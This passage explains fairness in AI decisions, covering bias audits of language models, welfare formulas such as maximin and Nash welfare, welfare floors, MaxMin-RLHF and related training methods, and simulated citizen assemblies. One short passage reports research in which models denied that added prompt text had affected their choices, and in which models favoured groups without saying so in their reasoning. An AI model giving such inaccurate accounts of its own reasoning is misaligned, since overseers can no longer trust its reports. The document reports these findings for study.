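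Across 13 models, decisions changed against the person 4.4 percentage points more often when the models worked out the person's group from a puzzle than when they read it on a label. Changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models solved more than 90% of the puzzles correctly, so misreading the group does not explain the shift. The table gives the rate of favourable changes minus the rate of unfavourable ones.

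| Group | With a label | With a puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| White | +2.8 | −0.1 |

Every group did worse with the puzzle, including men and White people. Hispanic people lost the most, at 5.0 points, and White people the least, at about 2.9. That gap is only about two points, so most of the drop is common to every group. This counts against the idea that the drop mainly reflects a prejudice against minorities that stays hidden until the label is removed.

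Solving a puzzle may itself make some models decide worse. Shafiei and colleagues tested this with puzzles that had no demographic content, and found that the extra reasoning accounted for most of the shift in the smaller models that anyone can download. In the leading models, the missing label did seem to be the cause, but the shifts were modest, and GPT-4o's was in the person's favour. An unfavourable decision may also be the right one, for example if the person has stolen from an employer.

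### Pain treatment by race and sex

The most careful of these audits, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found the least bias. Human bias in pain management is well documented, and American doctors give ethnic minority patients less pain relief than White patients. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight different patients, covering four races and both sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name.

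The study made 1,386 comparisons between a White man and every other patient. None was statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons in the study. When the correction was applied within each configuration separately, six were significant, and all six favoured Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than White men's on a scale from 0 to 10. With reasoning switched on, it also offered Black patients an opioid about 10 percentage points more often. A developer who assumed that the model had inherited doctors' bias against Black patients, and trained it to be more generous to them, would have widened the gap.

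The design made false alarms less likely than in most audits. Changing the patient's identity changed answers more often than rerunning the same prompt did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. Young and Matthews also used more than one name for each group. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, seemed to rate the pain of all other groups 0.13 points higher than that of a White man called Greg Baker. When the White man was called Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01. With only one name per group, an effect of the name Greg Baker might have looked like a bias against White men.

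The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. In 9 of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, the researchers could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

An extra 0.15 points in a rating will seldom change a prescription, but it could decide who gets treated if a hospital rations care by ranking equally ill patients on such ratings.

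The recommended opioid dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's race. For the same White man, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

### What else in the prompt changes the result

A prompt often contains more than the facts of the case, such as a relative's plea, a nurse's opinion or an administrator's record of last year's decisions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of additions like these. Models from five families chose which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers then added a short text in favour of one group, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save it, and ran the test again with the text favouring the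 other group.

The added text moved choices by 15 percentage points on average, while rerunning the same prompt moved them by about 1 point. In 44% of the conditions where a model had shown no detectable preference, the added text moved its choices further in one direction than the other. Suppose a model chooses A and B equally often when the prompt contains only the facts. A plea for A raises A's share to 70%, but a plea for B lowers it only to 45%. If half the prompts contain each plea, the model chooses A 57.5% of the time, although a swap test without the pleas would have found no preference.

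About 18% of the statistically significant effects went in the opposite direction to the added text. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the figure was 75%. Models that reasoned first often mentioned fairness or discrimination when this happened, so they may have been overcorrecting. The researchers later asked models about a sample of these answers from two of the tests. In 78% of cases, the model identified the added text but denied that it had affected the choice.

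When models used reasoning, social pressure, such as an emotional appeal or the user's preference, lost about 65% of its effect on this task. The effect of showing examples of earlier decisions more than tripled, because models treated them as clues to a hidden rule. So if a hospital shows a reasoning model last year's allocations, in which group B got nothing, the model may well repeat them.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from reasoning in an experiment about leisure. They had models rate 100 weekend activities and then, in separate conversations, asked them to choose randomly between two activities for a group of friends. Most models more often picked the activity they had rated higher. This bias fell with more reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed none at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 still had a strong bias at a very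 high setting, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and its picks.

Another of their experiments gives a reason for caution about that benefit. Models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, after reading that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Longer reasoning again went with less bias in most models. But a model may stop early when its first estimate would send the money and keep working when it wouldn't, which would produce the same pattern even if reasoning didn't help. Neither experiment involved demographic groups, although Betley and colleagues cite a hiring study in which models favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning it in their reasoning. In the pain audit, turning reasoning on changed the answers for all patients more than it changed the differences between groups.

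The leisure experiment also suggests that a hospital running a lottery would do better to draw the lots itself, under a rule fixed in advance. When GPT-5.5 could look up the time and use the digits as a source of chance, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often chose its rule after seeing the digits. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

### What a swap test cannot show

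Software can pass a swap test and still disadvantage a group. The American software that used health spending as a proxy for need did not take race as an input, so swapping a patient's race would have changed none of its scores. Language models can have a similar problem. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race did not. If homelessness lowers a patient's priority and is more common in group B, B's patients will wait longer even though swapping their race changes no decisions.

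Suppose the hospital holds a lottery for its 50 courses among patients who can arrive within an hour. In group A, 48 of the 80 patients can, but in group B only 6 of the 20 can. Patients in group A then have a 56% chance of treatment, compared with 28% in group B. To find this gap, an auditor has to compare how many people in each group get treated and how ill they are, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The hospital would also have to ask whether the one-hour rule has a medical purpose.

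A decision that changes with the group may be correct. A woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen may need a pregnancy test that a man with the same pain does not. Sickle-cell disease is more common among Black people, so a doctor might reasonably consider it sooner for a Black patient whose test results are not back yet. One of Young and Matthews' cases was a patient with sickle-cell pain, and they found that leaving it out did not change their conclusions for the models they tested first. Leaving out every case in which the group might matter medically would make an audit easier to interpret, but the audit would miss any bias in those cases.

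Differences in life expectancy are harder to judge. If the software maximises life-years, changing the patient's sex from male to female may move the patient up the list. A swap test cannot show whether this happens because the software gives more weight to women's welfare or because women are expected to live longer. Exchange rates inferred from models' choices have the same limitation. An auditor could find out by stating the same life expectancy in both versions and checking whether the difference disappears.

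## Objectives and rules that protect equal status

An auditor who shows that an objective disadvantages a group still has to find a better alternative. Remedies can change the formula that combines people's welfare, change whose feedback a model learns from, or forbid certain grounds for a decision.

### Four formulas and two policies

Suppose a government must choose between two policies for 100 people. Policy X gives 80 of them 10 units of welfare each and the other 20 people 1 unit each. Policy Y gives the same 80 people 8 units each and the other 20 people 7 units each.

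| Rule | Formula | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u1 + u2 + ... + un | 820 | 780 | X |
| Maximin | the smallest of u1, u2, ..., un | 1 | 7 | Y |
| Nash welfare | u1 × u2 × ... × un | 10^80 | about 1.4 × 10^89 | Y |
| Square-root priority | √u1 + √u2 + ... + √un | 273.0 | 279.2 | Y |

Nash welfare counts a 1% gain equally for everyone, however well off they are. The square-root rule is a prioritarian function.

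All four rules satisfy anonymity. If Ana is one of the 80 and Ben is one of the 20, swapping their welfare levels leaves the same list of numbers, so every score stays the same. Someone who chooses X would therefore choose it whoever the 20 were, and is not treating them as lesser people. Moving from X to Y lowers the welfare of the 80 by 160 units in total and raises that of the 20 by 120. The rules differ on whether those 120 units matter more because they go to people who have less.

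The four formulas belong to one family, in which each person's welfare is raised to a power and the results are added up. A power of 1 gives the sum, and a power of 0.5 gives the square-root rule. As the power approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of Nash welfare. Negative powers need a minus sign in front of the total, and when they are very large the ranking approaches that of maximin. X and Y tie at a power of about 0.7, so a government that gives only mild priority to the worse off could still choose X.

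Maximin can favour a small gain for the worst-off even when others lose far more. Suppose option Z gives everyone 7.1 units. Maximin ranks Z above Y, although under Z the 80 people would lose 72 units in total and the 20 would gain only 2. Nash welfare and the square-root rule both rank Y first.

Nash welfare has an advantage when nobody knows how to measure people's welfare on a common scale. If an analyst records Ana's welfare in units that make her numbers 20 times as large, the product becomes 20 times as large for every option, and the ranking does not change. The same mistake would give Ana 20 times her proper weight in a sum. But the ranking does depend on what level of welfare counts as zero, so a designer who uses Nash welfare to avoid arguing about units still has to justify that choice. Adding 20 units to everyone's welfare under both options makes X win, and a single person at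 zero reduces the whole product to zero, however well the others are doing.

### Floors as extra weight

A government that wants to maximise total welfare but objects to the result here can add a welfare floor. Suppose it can blend the two policies in any proportion and requires that nobody fall below 4 units. The blend with the highest total that meets this floor is halfway between X and Y. It gives the 80 people 9 units each and the 20 people 4 each, for a total of 800. That is 20 units, or about 2.4%, less than the total under X.

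Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a floor has the same effect as extra weight on the people it protects. Let b1, b2, ..., bn be the floors. Whatever maximises

w1u1 + w2u2 + ... + wnun, with each person's u at least b,

also maximises

(w1 + k1)u1 + (w2 + k2)u2 + ... + (wn + kn)un,

where each k is an extra weight that is never negative, and is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor.

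In the example, going all the way from Y to X would gain 160 units for the 80 people and lose 120 for the other 20. The gain and loss balance if each of the 20 has a weight of 160/120, or 1⅓, so the floor amounts to an extra weight of one third. The total also falls by one third of a unit for each unit the floor secures for the 20, so raising the floor by 1 unit for all of them lowers the total by 20 × ⅓, or about 6.7 units.

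Setting the weight directly would be much less reliable than setting the floor. At a weight of exactly 1⅓, every blend has the same score, but at 1.33 the government would choose X outright, and at 1.34 it would choose Y. The same all-or-nothing behaviour shut group B out of the hospital, and a floor avoids it. If patients in A gain 1.01 from treatment, a floor of 10 courses for B works like a weight of 1.01 on B's patients, which cancels A's advantage. The floor reduces the total gain by 0.1 units out of 50.5.

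A floor for a named group violates anonymity, but one that is the same for everyone satisfies it, because the extra weight goes to whoever would otherwise fall below the floor. The proof also relies on being able to blend options, which a language model can do by varying how often it gives each answer, but a council that can build only one bridge cannot.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several levels at which a developer could set the floors for a language model:

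- Nobody does worse than if the model chose between answers by tossing a coin.
- Nobody does worse than under a lottery between labellers.
- Nobody loses more than a fixed share, such as 5%, of the most they could have gained.
- Everybody gets at least the highest level that the developer can guarantee to all of them at once. This is maximin, with the total used to choose among the options that meet it.

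The first and third levels compare each person only with what she could have had, so applying the floor doesn't require a common scale across people, though calculating the total still does.

Raising the floors never increases the best total a developer can reach, and each further increase lowers that total by at least as much as the one before. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the 2,387 labellers whose chatbot preferences they had already used to study pooled feedback. The floors prevented the losses that some people suffered when only the sum was maximised, but average welfare fell further as the floor approached the coin-toss level. Most of this fall in average welfare came from a few people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's. When the researchers left one of these people out, the rest did better.

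They also describe a gentler limit, in which people accept personal losses in proportion to the public benefit. A number g between 0 and 1 measures how public-spirited a person is. A person accepts a loss if (1 − g) times the loss is no more than g times the gain in average welfare. Moving from Y to X raises the average by 0.4 units and takes 6 from each of the 20 people, so they would accept the move only if their g were about 0.94 or more. Very few people can be that public-spirited, which is a fair reason to think X treats the 20 badly even though it counts them equally.

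### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to the training of language models. Their method fits a separate reward model for each group of labellers. At each step of training it works out which group's average reward is lowest and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. In symbols, it looks for the model that maximises

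the smallest, over all groups, of (the group's average reward) − β × (distance from the original model),

where β sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

The developer needs to know which choices came from the same labeller, but not that labeller's group or demographics. She starts with, for example, two reward models and assigns each labeller to the one that better predicts that labeller's choices. She then refits each model to the labellers assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In tests with 60 simulated labellers from two groups, the method sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

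GPT-4 simulated the labellers in each group, and the groups preferred different styles of answer. With equal numbers in each group, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the original model's, according to each group's preferences. These are the results for one pair of groups.

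| Training | Wins by the first group's preferences | Wins by the second group's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The minority gained about 15 percentage points over the lopsided training, and the majority lost nothing. In two other pairs of groups, the minority gained about 10 points. However, the reward models for MaxMin-RLHF seem to have come from equal numbers of labellers in each group, so the first row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained 8 points, and in the other two pairs it gained 2 and 3. The judge also compared answers to only 50 prompts.

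In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of labellers wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both. When one group's gain is the other's loss, maximin can improve the minority's outcome only by making the majority's worse.

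Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the method protected them badly. The minority needed to be about 20% of the labellers to come close to parity, and its results worsened as its share fell towards 1%. This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's choices, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. If a group made 100 of the 10,000 comparisons in a dataset, the error in its reward model is roughly ten times what it would be with all 10,000, so training raises a score that does not match what the group wants.

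Their alternative uses everyone's choices to learn which features of an answer matter to people, and each group's own choices to learn how much weight that group puts on each feature. It beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate, with the clearest advantage for small minorities. Learning the features from everyone helps because groups usually want many of the same things, such as correct answers. It can help much less with a preference that only a small group has, since nobody else's choices contain information about it.

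Both methods have a problem with scale that more data would not solve. Choices between two answers reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards predicts the same choices. But the addition could stop that group from ever having the lowest average reward, and training would then ignore the group. Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every group's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which fixes the zero point. This assumption allows rewards to be compared across groups, but it does not show that groups with the same reward are equally well served.

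### Whose feedback to collect

Small groups would be easier to protect if developers had more of their feedback, but human feedback is expensive to collect. Developers increasingly let AI systems predict what people would choose, and these predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to decide where human answers are most needed.

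1. A small language model reads a written profile of each person and predicts that person's choice between two answers.
2. Three larger models make the same predictions, which gives an estimate of how wrong the small model is likely to be.
3. The method selects the comparison for which a real answer would most improve the objective, updates that person's score, and repeats this until the budget runs out.
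4. The developer trains the final model on real answers to the selected comparisons and AI predictions for the rest.

A person's score, U, is 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent her choices. The objective adds up w × (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ over everyone, where w is the person's weight and ρ is the power. When ρ is −5, the same reduction in error counts about 1.8 times as much for someone with a score of 0.77 as for someone with 0.90. The developer can separately give a chosen group a higher w.

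Ding and colleagues tested this on synthetic people from several world regions, with real answers limited to 20% of the comparisons. The designated group was a random tenth of the population. The table shows average scores for Africa, out of 100, before any model was trained on the labels.

| Priorities | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Designated tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
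| Equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Double weight for the designated group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The designated group gained 4 points, while everyone else lost a little. With the double weight and ρ at 1, its members received more than a third of all questions, and others lost more. Giving priority to badly represented people limits this favouritism, because the designated people soon become well represented and further questions to them count for less. Ding and colleagues proved that if ρ is negative enough and only one allocation is best for the worst-represented person, the method chooses that allocation whatever the weights are. A strong enough priority for the worst off therefore also protects against a hidden welfare weight of 1.01.

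The models predicted the choices of both new and familiar people better than models trained on other selections of the same size. With the priorities in the last row of the table, they closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on real answers alone, compared with 50–59% for the strongest rival method. In an exploratory test, 13 human raters gave the resulting model's answers about the same average rank as those from a model trained on every real answer, though they ranked the fully trained model first more often.

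Choosing priorities mattered much less than choosing informative questions. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues compared four sets of priorities, scores for familiar people differed by at most 0.13 points after training. A developer who doubles a group's weight when collecting feedback may therefore change the finished model very little.

Good data also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for a minority. A developer might predict every choice correctly and still train the model to give everyone the answer the majority prefers. Better data would at least let her see who loses, but she would still need one of the formulas or floors to decide what to do about it.

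### Lotteries between equal claims

None of the four formulas helps group B when every patient gains equally, because they depend only on final welfare levels. A lottery helps by equalising patients' chances, which is what Diamond wanted from his coin toss. In practice, claims are rarely exactly equal, so a hospital has to decide how similar they must be before it uses a lottery.

One way is to treat gains as equal when the difference between them is smaller than the error in measuring them. If the hospital's estimates are accurate to within 2%, patients with expected gains of 1.01 and 1.00 enter the same lottery. This rule is easy to explain, but a patient just outside the band may have no chance. The hospital could instead make each patient's chance proportional to the expected gain. Patients in A would then have a 50.1% chance and patients in B 49.6%, so a small error in the estimates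 would do little harm. But a patient who would gain twice as much would get only twice the chance, which seems too little if treatment would save her life and merely make the other patient more comfortable.

Maximin gives a third answer if the hospital applies it to each patient's expected gain instead of the final result. It would give patients in A a 49.9% chance and patients in B a 50.4% chance, which makes their expected gains equal. Each of the three methods yields about 0.1 units less than giving A every course.

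A single draw from all 100 patients would usually give B between 6 and 14 courses. To rule out an unlucky result for B as a whole, the hospital can instead draw 40 names from A and 10 from B. This requires a record of everyone's group, which some people will object to using, but each patient still has an even chance regardless of group.

Under the assumptions described earlier, pooled feedback for language models already works, on average, like a lottery between labellers. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that when people's choices were highly consistent, an equal-chance lottery left smaller differences in welfare between people than maximising total welfare did, in all four datasets. But the lottery left some people worse off than a coin toss between the answers would have, so a developer who cares most about preventing harm would do better with a welfare floor.

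### Retraining a model on a simulated assembly

A developer could let a representative group of citizens settle the conflicts instead of choosing a formula. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with simulated citizens after finding that language models' choices implied that some lives were worth more than others. They drew citizen profiles from 2023 United States census data and had a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as those citizens would. Six simulated citizens considered each question. The researchers then retrained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that its chance of choosing each outcome matched the share of simulated citizens who preferred it.

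They used 10,196 questions for training and kept 2,550 for testing. Retraining raised the small model's agreement with the majority of its assembly from 73.2% to 90.6% of the test questions. Its views on American policy also moved away from the cluster of views that most language models hold. Fairly simple training can therefore change a model's preferences on questions it has not seen, which is useful whatever preferences a developer wants it to have.

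A model that agrees with the majority can still fail to give a minority equal status. Suppose 80% of the population belongs to group A and 20% to group B, and everyone would save a member of their own group first. If six citizens are drawn at random, members of A have a majority about 90% of the time and members of B about 2% of the time, with ties in the rest. A model that matched every majority would put A's lives first in almost every case. Training the model on the share of citizens who chose each answer preserves the minority's view, but that view is lost if the model always gives the more likely answer.

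The choice of citizens also matters. An American assembly might well rank American lives above Norwegian ones, and no Norwegian would be there to object. Replacing GPT-4o's apparent preference for Nigerian lives with a preference for the assembly's compatriots would still leave the model biased, but in the opposite direction. The 90.6% figure does not show which way the retrained model's exchange rates moved.

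Simulated citizens are generated by a language model, so if that model associates certain groups with sympathetic or unsympathetic news stories, the citizens may do so too, and the smaller model will learn the association from them. Real citizens would also have prejudices, but they could hear from the people affected and change their minds. An assembly would probably protect minorities better if it first decided on general rules, such as whether nationality may ever affect a rescue, because people who would favour their own group in a single case may still reject a rule that lets everyone do so.

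### Written rules

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available" and that its benefits should not be concentrated in a few hands. An earlier version of the Model Spec, which thezvi discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had rules headed "Uphold fairness" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups".

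A commitment to fairness clearly rules out some objectives, such as one that weights people's welfare by race. But it doesn't settle whether to choose an objective that counts everyone's welfare the same or one that leaves nobody far behind, because both can be defended as fair. A developer who wants a model to behave predictably when the two conflict has to write down a formula, a minimum level of welfare or a set of worked examples.

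Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and promises to report the differences it finds. The constitution covers general-use Claude models, but some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. A hospital that buys a specialised system therefore needs to find out which rules applied to that system.

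Laws can be narrower and easier to check. An auditor could use a swap test to check whether a self-driving car obeys the German ban on distinctions by personal features. A hospital rule modelled on that ban would have prevented a weight of 1.01 for group A, but it would not have caught the health-spending software, which did not use race. The 2024 American regulation on disabled people's access to care comes closer to dealing with proxies, because it covers the measure of value an organisation uses as well as the patient's label.

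Officials can obey prohibitions without agreeing on what welfare is, but prohibitions are a poor guide to what to do instead. A hospital that is forbidden to consider a patient's group must still choose who gets its 50 courses of treatment when 100 people need them.

### Levelling down

Critics of equality often point out that making some people worse off can make people equal. Cutting everybody in option X to 1 unit would remove the gap between the 80 and the 20 without helping anyone, and hardly anyone thinks this is an improvement.

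The objection works against rules that penalise inequality itself. Suppose a rule scores each option by its average welfare minus the gap between the best and worst off. X scores 8.2 − 9 = −0.8, while giving everyone 1 unit scores 1. The sum, Nash welfare and the square-root rule all give X a much higher score. Maximin ranks the two options equally because the lowest level is 1 in both, but a designer can break the tie by comparing the next-worst-off people.

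Levelling down is a practical danger when a regulator requires equal rates of treatment. In the version of the hospital example where patients must arrive within an hour, only 6 of group B's 20 patients (30%) can do so. To equalise the rates, the hospital would have to treat only 30% of group A, using 24 courses, and leave 20 of its 50 courses unused. A floor for B would not require this, since it doesn't limit what A may have, and it would give the hospital a reason to pay for transport.

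A defender of equal rates can reply that unused courses would embarrass the hospital into solving the transport problem, while a hospital that may treat A regardless has little reason to solve it. That could be true over several years, but it would be hard to justify to the 20 patients who could have been treated in the meantime. The case for equal rates is stronger for goods whose value depends on what others have. If employers interview only the highest-ranked candidates, an advantage for A harms B, and removing it helps B. A correct measure of B's welfare already includes that harm, so the four formulas can account for it without valuing equality for its own sake.

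### The price of protecting very few people

A more serious objection is that protecting a few people can impose a large total loss on everyone else. Suppose one option gives 99 people 10 units each and one person nothing, and another gives the 99 people 9 units each and the last person 1. Maximin favours the second option, although the 99 people lose 99 units in total and the last person gains only 1. Nash welfare also favours the second, because the product for the first option is zero. The square-root rule favours the first, by about 313 to 298.

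In Wojtowicz and colleagues' test, a few labellers accounted for most of the loss caused by floors, which shows that this can happen with real preferences. If everyone else does better when such a person is missing from the data, a developer may be tempted to improve the average by not recruiting people like that, or by treating their answers as noise.

Rules that prioritise the worst-off person also call for caution because they tend to pick out the person whose welfare has been estimated least accurately. Someone who labelled carelessly, for example, may appear to want the opposite of what everyone else wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how reliably they could estimate the effect of each person's participation on each other person by randomly splitting every labeller's choices in half and comparing the two sets of estimates. The correlation was 0.90 for kidney allocation, where each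 person had made about 400 comparisons or more, but only 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for the Moral Machine. With data like the last two, a developer cannot say with confidence whose participation harms or benefits whom.

These are good reasons to avoid pure maximin over individuals. They count less against a modest floor, such as a guarantee that nobody does worse than under a coin toss, and even less when the floor protects a group large enough to measure well. A designer can also cap the extra weight from the theorem. If protecting someone would require counting her welfare more than, say, five times as much as other people's, the designer could lower the floor until the weight is within the cap, and disclose the change. The cap of five would be arbitrary, but everyone could see it and argue about it.

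### Who draws the groups

The outcome of a rule that protects groups depends on how people are divided into groups. Suppose the 20 people who get 1 unit under option X all belong to ethnic group B, but half of them live in the north and half in the south, and the 80 others are split the same way. If the government applies maximin to the average welfare of each ethnic group, the lowest average is 1 under X and 7 under Y, so it chooses Y. If it applies maximin to regions, each region averages 8.2 under X and 7.8 under Y, so it chooses X. A government that wanted X could therefore apply the rule to regions and still accurately call it maximin.

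MaxMin-RLHF uses software to sort labellers into clusters by their choices, so it can find a minority that does not appear in any census. But the developer still decides how many clusters to look for. If she looks for two, a small minority with unusual preferences may end up inside a larger cluster and have little effect on its reward model. Members of the same ethnic group may also end up in different clusters, and then nobody checks how that ethnic group fares as a whole.

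A designer could treat each person as a separate group, as the four formulas do. This restores anonymity but requires making estimates for individuals from little data. Checking a long list of overlapping groups, as Brodkey and colleagues' method can, is a reasonable compromise, though it protects only the groups on the list.

Whoever has the power to name a favoured group can use it to help the strong as easily as the weak. The designated group in Ding and colleagues' experiment was random, and their example of a group that an application might favour was students who prefer guided questions to short answers. The same setting would let a company favour its highest-paying customers, or a government its supporters. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that weights and floors "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but reply that pooled feedback already sets weights through the choice of labellers,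 where few people can see them. That is a strong argument for publishing the weights, the floors and the list of groups, but it doesn't settle who should have the authority to set them.
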